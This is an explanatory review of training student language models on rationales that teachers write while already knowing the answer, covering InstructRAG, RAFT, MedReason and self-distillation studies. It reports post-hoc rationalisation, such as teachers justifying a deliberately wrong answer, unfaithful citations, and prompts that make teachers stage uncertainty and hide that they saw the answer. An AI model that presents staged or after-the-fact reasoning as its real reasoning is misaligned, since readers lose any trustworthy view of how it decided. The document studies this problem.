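# Rationales Written from Known Answers: Do They Make a Student Model More Explainable or Only More Plausible?

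## What is a rationale written from a known answer?

A rationale written from a known answer is an explanation whose author had the correct answer to a question before writing the reasons for it. The author is usually a large language model, a program that can answer questions in prose because it has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Developers use these rationales to train other models, mostly smaller ones. The model that writes the rationales is called the teacher and the model that learns from them is called the student, though in some projects one model does both. The student learns by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Transferring a skill from teacher to student in this way is called distillation.

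Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents and the model answers with those documents in its input. The following invented example shows what the teacher receives.

> **Question:** When did the lighthouse at Port Ellery get its first electric lamp?
>
> **Document 1:** The Port Ellery light opened in 1871 with an oil burner. The harbour board replaced the burner with an electric lamp in 1924.
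>
> **Document 2:** The Port Ellery herring fleet reached its greatest size, sixty boats, in 1911.
>
> **Document 3:** Electricity came to Port Ellery in 1919, and within months electric lamps lit the harbour front.
>
> **Correct answer:** 1924

A teacher that sees the question and the documents, but no answer, might write this:

> According to Document 3, electric lamps lit the harbour front soon after 1919. That could include the lighthouse, but the document does not mention it. In Document 1, the lighthouse keeps its oil burner until 1924, which rules out 1919. Document 2 is about fishing. The answer is 1924.

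This is an answer-blind rationale. A teacher that also sees the answer might write an answer-conditioned one:

> The lighthouse got its first electric lamp in 1924. Document 1 confirms this, since it records that the harbour board replaced the oil burner in that year. Documents 2 and 3 concern other matters. The answer is 1924.

Every statement in both texts is true, and both reach the correct answer. But the answer-blind text discusses the tempting wrong date, 1919, and gives a reason to reject it, while the answer-conditioned text opens with the conclusion and never discusses 1919. A student could learn from the answer-conditioned text how to support a date, but would find it harder to learn how to choose between two.

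Real texts differ in a similar way. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had one model write chains of thought (step-by-step reasoning that leads up to an answer) for 935 mathematics problems, with and without being shown the answer. When the model was shown the answer, 47.4% of the chains stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% when it was not. An early answer therefore suggests that the model was shown the answer but does not prove it, since about a quarter of the chains written without the answer also state one early.

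Now suppose the answer sheet has a misprint and reads 1919. The answer-blind teacher never sees the sheet, but the other teacher could write a plausible but false rationale saying that the lighthouse got its lamp in 1919, when electric light came to the harbour front, and that the lamp of 1924 was a later replacement. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports a test of this kind that replaced the correct answer in the teacher's input with a random wrong one. The teacher ended on that wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. This behaviour is usually called post-hoc rationalisation, which means justifying an answer already fixed instead of deriving it.

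### Plausible, faithful and true

A rationale can be judged on its plausibility, its faithfulness and, if it makes claims about the world, its factual accuracy. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing these two properties. They drew on Herman (2017), who had separated persuasive explanations from descriptive ones in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Factual accuracy is whether each statement in the rationale is true, whatever part it played in producing the answer.

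Any two of these can hold while the remaining one fails, as three more versions of the lighthouse case show.

| What the model writes | What actually produced its answer | Plausible? | Steps true? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Document 1 dates the electric lamp to 1924, so the answer is 1924." | The model recalled 1924 from its training and made no use of the documents | Yes | Yes | No |
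| "Electric lamps lit the harbour front in 1919, so the lighthouse got its lamp then." | This same inference from Document 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "1924 is the latest year in the documents, so the answer is 1924." | A habit of choosing the latest year | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether the final answer is correct is also a separate matter. Here, the habit of choosing the latest year happens to give the right date, even though the sensible-looking inference from the harbour front gives the wrong one.

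Recall from training is the case that should worry users of RAG most. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate it with the capital of Germany. A model can produce "Berlin" from memory, look for a document that agrees, and cite it. The output is then identical to that of a model that really took the answer from the document. For a citation to count as faithful, on their definition, the document must be among those retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. In their experiments up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Someone who opens the cited document will still find the supporting sentence there, which is worth something. What they cannot learn from it is whether the model would have followed the document had its memory been out of date. (Much of the RAG literature calls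 an answer "faithful" when the documents support it. Wallat and colleagues call that correctness, and it is a different property.)

A model can also give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and then to explain its judgement. The model judged 80 of the first 100 test items correctly. The researchers graded the explanations for those 80 by hand and scored only 34.68% as correct. They gave partial credit and penalised explanations that were true but left out a needed point, so the figure measures completeness as well as truth. The model was also a small network from 2018, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models give incorrect explanations for correct answers.

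Faithfulness is the hardest of the three properties to check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot rate it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that presents highlighted parts of the input as its reasons, choosing random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted words would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided. The stakes can be high when people take an explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,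 and a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it is more useful to ask whether one is faithful enough for a given purpose.

In the literature on distillation, "rationale" mostly means free text, but Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, use it for a set of highlighted input words and call free text a "natural language explanation". Free text tends towards persuasion. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) notes that researchers often interpret such explanations as attempts to be plausible, and that people can write explanations for wrong labels too. Jacovi and Goldberg had already made a closely related point, that when systems learn to explain by imitating written explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

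### Why write the reasons backward?

Distillation does not require rationales. *Position* (2026) defines distillation without rationales as training on pairs (*x*, *y*) of an input and the teacher's answer, whereas distillation with rationales uses triples (*x*, *r*, *y*) that include the reasoning *r*. Developers include rationales because they expect that training on them, as *BRIDGE* (2025) states, "yields better generalization and interpretability". For RAG, the promised interpretability often means answers that are easier to verify, as in *InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024).

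Question sets usually come with an answer key but seldom with worked reasoning, and paying people to write the reasoning is expensive. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes expert-checked answers as abundant and step-by-step derivations as scarce. It calls the remedy reverse chain-of-thought generation, in which a model receives a question and a fixed answer and writes coherent reasoning that leads from the question to the answer.

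An unaided teacher also fails on hard questions. The standard recipe, as Lee and colleagues describe it, is to let the teacher attempt each question several times and keep only the attempts that end in the correct answer. This correctness filter removes the questions that the teacher never solves, which are likely the ones a student could learn the most from. Showing the teacher the answer allows these questions to be included in the training set.

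Both routes use the answer key. The answer-blind route uses it to select among finished attempts, so a correct ending is at least some evidence that the reasoning works. That evidence is weak on a multiple-choice question, where a guess often succeeds. When the teacher is given the answer before writing, as in the answer-conditioned route, a correct ending shows little more than that the teacher followed instructions.

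Developers have noticed the risk, and their prompts handle it differently. One prompt in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) gives the teacher the answer and asks it to write as if it were solving the question from scratch. The reasoning must include natural uncertainty and self-correction and give no hint that the teacher had the answer, so any hesitation in it is staged. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) puts more emphasis on truth. Its prompt supplies evidence documents and a student's faulty draft, describes the answer as "a checking hint, not evidence", and forbids the teacher to invent facts to justify it. It also forbids any mention of the supplied answer, so a later reader could not tell how the text was produced.

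Under either instruction, the teacher writes with an answer that the student will not have in use. Let *Q* be the question, *D* the documents, *A* the answer and *R* the rationale. The teacher draws its rationale from *P*(*R* | *Q*, *D*, *A*), the distribution of rationales it is likely to write given the question, documents and answer. The student in use must draw from *P*(*R* | *Q*, *D*), because nobody has the answer yet. This difference is the train-test mismatch, which in our example is the difference between explaining 1924 and finding it. Peng and colleagues argue that a student can learn from such texts a linear, confident style that suits a known answer and fails when the answer is unknown.

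### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers in this field first used the word "rationalisation" for a method they recommended. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the arcade game Frogger, then used the recordings to train a network to explain a game-playing program's moves as a human player would. They acknowledged that these explanations need not reflect how the program had decided, and they counted it a success that people found the explanations more satisfying than the alternatives.

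A year later Camburu and colleagues compared a model that gave its verdict before explaining it with models that explained first. The verdict-first model kept its accuracy, at about 84%, but produced the poor explanations described above. When the explanation came first and a second network judged from it alone, accuracy fell by about two points, while the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%, and to 64.27% with a better network. Part of that rise may be due to model selection, because the researchers chose the explain-first models for the quality of their explanations and the verdict-first model only for its verdicts.

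In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave the two orders their lasting names. They collected short human explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life and trained a language model to produce similar ones in two settings. In "reasoning", the model received the question and the choices, while in "rationalisation" it also received the answer, followed by the word "because". Feeding the "reasoning" texts to a separate question-answering model raised its accuracy on development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. They wrote that rationalisations could not count as commonsense reasoning but did make the model "more accessible and interpretable". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) later used "rationalisation" in *STaR* for the step of showing a model the answers to problems it had failed.

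The explanations from the two settings were hard to tell apart. Asked what a hiker packs his food in, the model wrote in one setting that "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies", and in the other that "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". Often the two versions were identical or differed only in word order. People who saw an explanation without its question guessed the answer correctly 42% of the time in both settings. The human annotators had seen the correct answer before they wrote, so even the "reasoning" setting, despite its name, taught the model to imitate explanations written from a known answer.

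The claim that such training makes a model more interpretable dates back to at least 2019, and it is ambiguous. Training a student on answer-conditioned rationales might make its own rationales more plausible, more accurate in their steps, or more faithful, and it can improve one of these without improving the others. The teacher's rationale is unfaithful as an account of where its answer came from, since the answer was in the prompt. But the student gets no answer in its prompt, so its rationales could still be faithful. It may come to depend on the reasons it writes, or it may settle on an answer early and then write a polished justification. Readers can rate a rationale's plausibility, and they can check whether its steps are true against the documents or other reliable sources. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as altering the rationale or removing a cited document,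 to see whether the answer changes.

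## How are rationales made from retrieved documents and used for training?

InstructRAG (Wei et al.) is a simple, well-documented method for training a RAG model on rationales written from known answers. It needs only a set of questions and their answers, a retriever and a language model.

### The InstructRAG recipe

For each training question, a retriever searches Wikipedia, split into blocks of up to 100 words, and returns the five blocks that match best. It returns ten for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several articles. The retriever uses only the question, and nothing filters or reorders its results, so the model receives irrelevant blocks along with useful ones.

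The teacher then receives the question, these documents and the correct answer. It is prompted to identify the useful documents and to "explain how the contents lead to the answer". The prompt also includes an instruction, which varies by benchmark, to give clear reasoning and a concise conclusion. For the Port Ellery question, the teacher would receive all three documents and "1924", and would probably write something close to the answer-conditioned rationale shown earlier.

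Wei and colleagues next check whether the correct answer appears word for word in the rationale. They use this check only to measure quality. Their published algorithm adds every rationale to the training set, and they leave filtering to future work.

The last step is fine-tuning. Let *q* be a question, *D* its retrieved documents and *r* the rationale. Training adjusts the student's parameters to maximise the average of log *p*(*r* | *q*, *D*), where *p*(*r* | *q*, *D*) is the probability that the student would write exactly this rationale for this question and these documents. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the quantity is a sum over the tokens of the rationale:

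> log *p*(*r* | *q*, *D*) = Σₜ log *p*(*r*ₜ | *q*, *D*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how well the student predicts the teacher's next token from the question, the documents and the teacher's earlier tokens. The student does not receive the correct answer as input and has to learn to produce it as part of *r*, where it usually appears near the end.

When the student is used after training, its prompt also contains the documents, the question and a request to answer from its own knowledge and the provided information. The prompt does not ask for a rationale, but the student writes one because every training example had one.

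This objective rewards imitation and nothing else. A false step in the teacher's text counts as much as a true one.

By default the teacher and the student are the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the student cannot be learning from a better-informed teacher. The student gets the correct answers and a habit of going through the documents before answering from the training text. Wei and colleagues also tested a version without training, in which the prompt includes two sample questions with rationales for the model to copy.

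### When the documents lack the answer

The retrieved documents often do not lead to the answer, although the method assumes they do. The share of questions for which at least one retrieved document contains the answer ranges from 40.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 82.2% on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers. These figures overstate how often the documents support the answer, because a document can contain the right name or date in an unrelated sentence.

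The full prompt has a rule for such cases. If no document fits the answer, the teacher must "explain the answer only based on your own knowledge" and leave the documents out of it. Suppose that the search had missed Document 1 in the lighthouse example. The teacher might then write this (again an invented text):

> None of the documents gives the date of the lighthouse's first electric lamp. From my own knowledge, the Port Ellery lighthouse changed to electric light in 1924. The answer is 1924.

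The teacher copied the date from its prompt and had no other knowledge of it. The student must learn to produce this text from one document about herring boats and another about the harbour front. It can memorise the date, which will not help with questions about other lighthouses, or learn to follow "from my own knowledge" with a confident guess.

Sometimes the teacher knows the answer, and then the rule does no harm. Wei and colleagues show a case where their trained student finds no relevant document and answers correctly from memory. How often this is possible depends on the benchmark. Without documents, the same Llama model answers 69.4% of questions on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, but only 22.8% on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works that are often obscure. The documents lack the answer for 31.3% of PopQA questions, and for many of those the teacher must be explaining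 a fact it has never learned.

Wei and colleagues support the reliability of their rationales with a 98% consistency rate, the share of rationales that contain the correct answer. The rate covers only questions for which at least one document also contains that answer. Because the teacher already has the answer, the rate would be just as high if every step before the conclusion were false, so it does not address this problem.

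Over all training questions the rate falls to 89%, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that missing documents significantly harm the quality of the rationales. By a rough calculation, about 70% of the rationales for questions without a supporting document still state the correct answer. This assumes that retrieval works about as well on the training questions as the published figures suggest, and that both rates are simple averages over the five benchmarks. In some of these rationales, the teacher will have recalled the answer from memory. The others explain an answer that the teacher could not have found in the documents or recalled, and no step in the method removes them.

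*OCC-RAG* (2026) instead trains the student to refuse when the documents don't contain the answer. Its teacher, Qwen3.5-27B, writes a trace in fixed sections, one of which labels the question answerable or unanswerable before the trace gives any answer. A filter then drops traces whose answer does not match the answer key and, for unanswerable questions, any trace that gives an answer. Without Document 1, this student would learn to write that the documents do not settle the date. It may also decline questions it could have answered from memory, which would lower its score on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

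### What the student gains

The fairest comparison is with plain fine-tuning, which trains the same model on the same questions and documents but with only the answer as the target. Wei and colleagues gave both student models identical prompts at inference.

| Benchmark | Some document contains the answer (%) | Plain fine-tuning (%) | InstructRAG fine-tuning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
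| PopQA | 68.7 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 73.5 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 4.6 |
| Natural Questions | 68.8 | 56.6 | 65.7 | 9.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 40.7 | 56.1 | 57.2 | 1.1 |
| ASQA | 82.2 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 3.8 |

The student trained on rationales does better on all five datasets. Its gain is smallest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where retrieval fails most often. Retrieval quality does not explain the whole pattern, though, because ASQA has the best retrieval and the second-smallest gain.

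On most of these benchmarks, a response counts as correct if the correct answer appears anywhere in it. This favours a student that writes more, because a rationale has more chances than a bare answer to match the expected wording. A student would receive full credit even if it mentioned the correct date for the lighthouse's lamp, 1924, but rejected it and concluded that the date was 1919. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses tend to score higher.

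GPT-4o can recognise a correct answer in different words, so InstructRAG also reports its judgments of the responses on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. These judgments raised the plain student's score from 56.6% to 65.1%, and the InstructRAG student's only from 65.7% to 69.7%. The gap between the two shrank from 9.1 points to 4.6, so about half of the largest gain in the table disappears. The remaining gain is still worthwhile, but there are no such figures for the other four benchmarks.

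Wei and colleagues include an example of a flawed rationale that string matching would accept. The question is where Catherine Tishem was born, and the answer key has Norwich. In the rationale, the model cites a document that places her in Norwich only as an exile, infers that she was not born there, and finds that another document points to Antwerp, but then concludes "the answer is Norwich". The GPT-4o judge rejected this response because the conclusion contradicts the reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model probably drew the answer from memory.

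They also varied how the teacher wrote the rationales, on two of the benchmarks:

| What the student trained on | PopQA (%) | ASQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answers (plain fine-tuning) | 61.0 | 43.8 |
| A fixed template naming the documents that contain the answer | 59.6 | 46.3 |
| Rationales from the 8B teacher, without documents | 64.5 | 45.2 |
| Rationales from the 8B teacher, without the answer | 65.2 | 46.4 |
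| Rationales from the 8B teacher, with both (default) | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Rationales from a 70B teacher, with both | 67.0 | 49.1 |

Withholding the answer from the teacher lowers the student's scores very little. The answer-blind teacher, an 8B model, had to work out each answer itself and must often have been wrong. Its student still kept 4.2 of the 5.2 points gained on PopQA and 2.6 of the 3.8 gained on ASQA. The one-point difference on PopQA amounts to 14 of its 1,399 test questions. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that giving the teacher the answer made students worse. Here it helps slightly, but most of the benefit seems to come from having the teacher write about the documents, whether or not it is given the answer.

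A student trained on rationales written without documents still beat plain fine-tuning by 3.5 points on PopQA and 1.4 on ASQA. The teacher saw only the question and the answer, so its rationales could not show how to separate useful documents from irrelevant ones. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that InstructRAG teaches that skill. Longer responses may explain part of the gain, given how the benchmarks are scored. The further gain when the teacher also sees documents is more plausibly a real improvement in the student's reading of them. The content of the rationales matters too, since students trained on the fixed template did worse than plain fine-tuning on PopQA.

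A teacher almost nine times the size improved scores by only 0.8 points on PopQA and 1.5 on ASQA.

### What supports the claim of trustworthiness

Wei and colleagues write that their method improves "both generation accuracy and trustworthiness". They measured accuracy on all five benchmarks. Their main evidence for trustworthiness is two citation scores on ASQA. Citation precision is roughly the share of citations that support the statement they accompany, and citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.

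The InstructRAG student scored 65.7 for citation precision and 70.5 for citation recall. Self-RAG, which trains a model to decide when to search and to grade what it finds, scored 69.7 on both when built on the same Llama model, four points higher on precision and slightly lower on recall. A larger Self-RAG model, built on the older Llama 2 13B, scored highest on both, with 70.3 and 71.3. Plain fine-tuning produces no citations, so it has no scores to compare.

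The version of InstructRAG without training scored higher than all of these, with a citation precision of 70.9 and a citation recall of 74.1. Fine-tuning the same model on the rationales raised its ASQA accuracy from 44.7% to 47.6% but lowered both citation scores. If citation scores measure trustworthiness, the fine-tuned model was less trustworthy than the same model prompted with two examples.

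These scores also measure support, not faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one RAG citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. The closest Wei and colleagues come to evidence of faithfulness is a plot of the student's attention (the internal weights that govern how much each part of the input contributes) for a single ASQA question, where the weights concentrate on the one document that contains the answer. They did not ask readers to verify answers with and without the rationales, though easier verification is one of the method's claimed advantages. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) nevertheless presents InstructRAG as the method "for tasks requiring high interpretability".

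### Quotations and knowledge graphs

A rationale is easier to check if it quotes its sources. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a question, its documents and the verified answer, and asked for reasoning with word-for-word quotations between special markers. In the paper's example, the question is where a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. The rationale quotes one passage that links the family to The Oberoi Group and another that places the group's head office in Delhi. A simple text search can confirm that such quotations appear in the documents, which isn't possible with a paraphrase.

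In RAFT, most training examples contain one or more "golden" documents, from which the answer follows, together with "distractors" that do not help. Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed the golden documents from the rest, "compelling the model to memorize answers instead of deriving them from the context". The best share of examples with golden documents was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the benchmark. Removing some golden documents makes sense in their setting, where a company wants a model to answer questions about one fixed collection and the test questions draw on the same documents as the training questions. But the target text stays the same when the golden documents are removed so, as they describe the recipe, the student learns to produce quotations from documents that are not in its input.

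Adding the reasoning to the training answers improved accuracy in most cases. With a Llama 2 7B student, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 73.3% on PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and from 25.6% to 35.3% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. On three benchmarks for writing software calls, the effect ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 1.6. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the student's quotations were accurate.

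An example chosen to illustrate RAFT's strengths gives some reason to check. The question asks for a screenwriter who worked on *Evolution* and on a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni, which the documents identify as *The Family Man*. The student correctly answers David Weissman, but wrongly states in its rationale that Cage and Leoni starred in *Evolution*, merging the two films and skipping the link that the question was meant to test.

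*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) replaced documents with a knowledge graph, a database of medical entities, such as symptoms, diseases and drugs, and the relations between them. Its pipeline extracts the entities in the question and in the correct answer, then finds the shortest paths between them in the graph. For one patient with a brain tumour, a path runs from "difficulty walking" through "ataxia" (poor coordination) to "medulloblastoma". GPT-4o selects up to three relevant paths for each pair of entities, then writes a rationale from the question, the answer and those paths.

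MedReason searches its graph only for paths to the correct answer, so the answer shapes the evidence as well as the explanation. InstructRAG's retriever searches using the question, so it can return documents that favour a wrong answer. A doctor making a diagnosis would also have to consider what else the symptoms could indicate, and a wrong diagnosis may well have equally short paths in the graph.

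MedReason's prompt instructs GPT-4o to "pretend to generate multiple plausible reasoning paths", use the supplied paths as if it had discovered them, and mention neither those paths nor the answer. The prompt from *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* requires the same pretence of discovery. MedReason's prompt adds a safeguard by instructing the teacher not to assume the supplied answer is correct and to point out any discrepancy it finds.

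A filter then has a language model answer each question using its rationale, and keeps the rationale if the answer is correct. This reduced the number of rationales from 45,725 to 32,682. Wu and colleagues say the filter ensures logical validity and factual accuracy, but the model can answer by copying the conclusion at the end of each rationale. Filtering raised a student model's average accuracy by 1.1 points.

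Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the finished set raised its average over eight medical test sets from 45.8% to 51.2%. Another set of GPT-4o rationales, made for the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1, raised it to 49.9% and gave higher scores on three of the eight. Wu and colleagues did not train a student on answers alone, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the rationales and how much from training on medical questions.

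MedReason consulted doctors, which few projects of this kind do. Specialists in seven fields compared pairs of rationales, one from MedReason and one from the rival set, and picked the one that was more accurate and easier to understand. They preferred MedReason's in every field. This is useful evidence about the training text, though each vote combined accuracy and clarity. The comparison did not cover what the student model writes after training.

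One of the student's rationales, which Wu and colleagues print under the label "Accurate Reasoning", shows why that matters. The patient has type 2 diabetes, feels full early and vomits food hours after eating, and the question asks which change of medication would best control her blood sugar. The student correctly chooses to add dapagliflozin, but describes it as a DPP-4 inhibitor when it is an SGLT2 inhibitor. It also classes sitagliptin, a DPP-4 inhibitor, as a GLP-1 receptor agonist, and describes semaglutide as blocking the GLP-1 receptor when it activates it. It mentions abnormal cholesterol levels that appear nowhere in the case. HuatuoGPT-o1's response, printed alongside as the example of inaccurate knowledge, classifies all three drugs correctly and identifies that the patient's stomach empties too slowly, but chooses the wrong drug. A reader who used the final answers to decide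 which explanation to trust would therefore choose the one with the false pharmacology, although one example doesn't show how common such errors are.

### Stronger teachers and better-fitting text

More recent projects often use a separate, stronger teacher. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, applied the method to a test for operators of American nuclear reactors. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received each practice question with its four options, the correct answer and passages from official handbooks, and explained why that answer was right. The researchers then trained Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on one workstation, on the 3,577 resulting rationales. Its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 75.6% without retrieval, and to 79.8% with handbook passages in its input, against a pass mark of 80%.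 Like MedReason, the study had no student trained on answers alone.

Hwang and colleagues also trained students in the style of RAFT, with retrieved passages in the training input. These students scored 2.2 to 2.3 points lower than students trained without passages when both groups received the same kind of passages in the test.

Hwang and colleagues favour an explanation that is another form of missing evidence. The teacher's passages came from a search by meaning and the student's from a search by keywords, so a rationale could rely on a passage that the student never saw. They write that such training "associates confident assertion with contexts that do not license it". They noticed the mismatch only afterwards and have not tested its effect. They also consider that the handbooks may be so clean that practice in ignoring distractors has little value.

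A teacher model that isn't shown the correct answer avoids explaining an answer it could not have found, provided it receives the same documents as the student. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), a large reasoning model receives only a question and the retrieved documents, and its reasoning and answer become the training text for a smaller model. With five full documents per question, the average training example was 74,641 tokens long, so the researchers had to summarise the documents to fit the training onto their hardware.

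*Beyond the Answer* combines both approaches. The student first attempts each question several times, and a teacher then edits its best draft. If the draft reached the correct answer, the teacher improves it using the documents, without being given the answer separately. The teacher sees the answer only if the draft failed. The student, Qwen3-8B, was trained on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several steps, and was also tested on other benchmarks. Responses are scored by exact match, which gives longer responses no advantage.

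| Training text | MuSiQue (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Bare answers | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Rationales in the style of STaR | 51.0 | 61.3 |
| New rationales from the teacher | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| The student's drafts, edited by the teacher | 58.4 | 68.6 |

On the benchmark used for training, training on bare answers worked almost as well as training on the best rationales and better than training on the others. This supports the suspicion that InstructRAG's scoring inflated its results. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which the student had not trained on, training on bare answers made it worse than no training, while training on edited drafts improved it by 17 points. In these tests, good rationales mainly help the student apply its skill to new kinds of question.

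It also matters whose words the student learns. Training on rationales that the same teacher wrote from scratch, with the same access to answers and documents, led to a score 20 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than training on edited drafts. RAFT, MedReason and the reactor project all train on text that a different model wrote from scratch. InstructRAG's default teacher is the same model as the student, so the two share vocabulary and habits, which may be one reason why a much larger teacher added so little. A teacher's skill at repairing drafts also does not predict how much its student will learn. When *Beyond the Answer* replaced the teacher, Qwen3-14B, with a version of Gemma 4 that repaired slightly more of the failed drafts, the student's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 68.6% to 62.4%.

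Before training, an untrained copy of the student tries to answer each question from the documents and the edited draft, and the pipeline favours drafts that make the correct answer most probable. The copy may find the answer without using the draft, so *Beyond the Answer* warns that passing this test does not establish that the draft's steps are correct.

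## Does seeing the answer change what the teacher writes?

Seeing the answer changes what the teacher writes, and how much depends on how much of the answer the teacher sees. In one experiment, showing the teacher a full worked solution cut its text to a seventh of the usual length. A short solution barely changed the style but still had a large effect on where the reasoning ended.

### What the student cannot copy

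The train-test mismatch is the gap between the teacher's *P*(*R* | *Q*, *A*) and the student's *P*(*R* | *Q*), where the question *Q* includes any retrieved documents. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, worked out the best that a student can do about this mismatch. They studied self-distillation, where one model is both student and teacher. The student writes an attempt at a problem, and the teacher, which has a reference solution in its prompt, predicts each token of that attempt. Training then pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

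They proved that the ideal student predicts the average of what the teacher would predict, taken over everything the teacher might have seen. Let *w* be the next token, *c* the text so far, *q* the teacher's prediction and *s* the ideal student's. If the hidden information is an answer *a*, then

> *s*(*w* | *Q*, *c*) = Σₐ *P*(*a* | *Q*, *c*) · *q*(*w* | *Q*, *a*, *c*)

The student's remaining loss at this point equals the mutual information between the next token and the answer, which is how much seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about the next token. Ordinary fine-tuning on finished rationales leads to the same average, because it also trains the student to predict the teacher's tokens without seeing the answer.

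Suppose that the search misses Document 1 in the lighthouse example, and that the remaining documents make 1919 and 1924 equally likely. The teacher opens its rationale with whichever year it is shown as the answer. The student cannot tell the two cases apart, so its best policy is to give each year a probability of one half. It therefore has one bit of uncertainty about which year to write, while the teacher has none.

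The student's writing shows none of this doubt, because the teacher never wrote that the date was unclear. The student asserts 1919 half the time and 1924 the other half, always in the teacher's confident style. It then continues from the chosen date as a teacher would after being given that date. If the formula describes real students, rationales that open with the answer train them to guess first and justify afterwards.

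The proof has a loophole. Each training question has only one answer, so a student with enough capacity could memorize the answers and bring its loss on those questions to zero, but this wouldn't help it answer new ones.

Hossain and colleagues also measured when the teacher's advantage is largest. They cut off a small model's attempts at mathematics problems at various points and let the same model continue from there, with or without extra information. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the correct answer in 37% of continuations on its own, 61% with the final answer in view and 77% with the full reference solution. An unrelated solution did not help (32%). When the original attempt had succeeded, the full solution raised the rate only from 95% to 99%. The mismatch is therefore largest on questions the student cannot yet solve, which are also the ones where developers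 have most reason to show the teacher the answer.

### What changes in the wording

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed, and varied what else was in the prompt. They counted how often its responses used ten words that tend to signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The last column below shows these counts divided by response length.

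| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct (%) | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A short written solution | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Its own earlier response, written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning behind it | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

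When the model could see the full solution, it mostly condensed the reasoning already in its prompt. Part of the difference from the first row may instead be because 70% of the unaided attempts failed, and failed attempts may run longer.

The short written solution is more relevant here because answer keys seldom include the reasoning. It raised accuracy from 30% to 78% but hardly changed the text's length or rate of hesitation, so a reader would be unlikely to tell from the tone that the model had seen a solution. A bare answer reveals even less, and Kim and colleagues did not test one. But Lee and colleagues' count of early answer statements shows that a bare answer does leave some trace.

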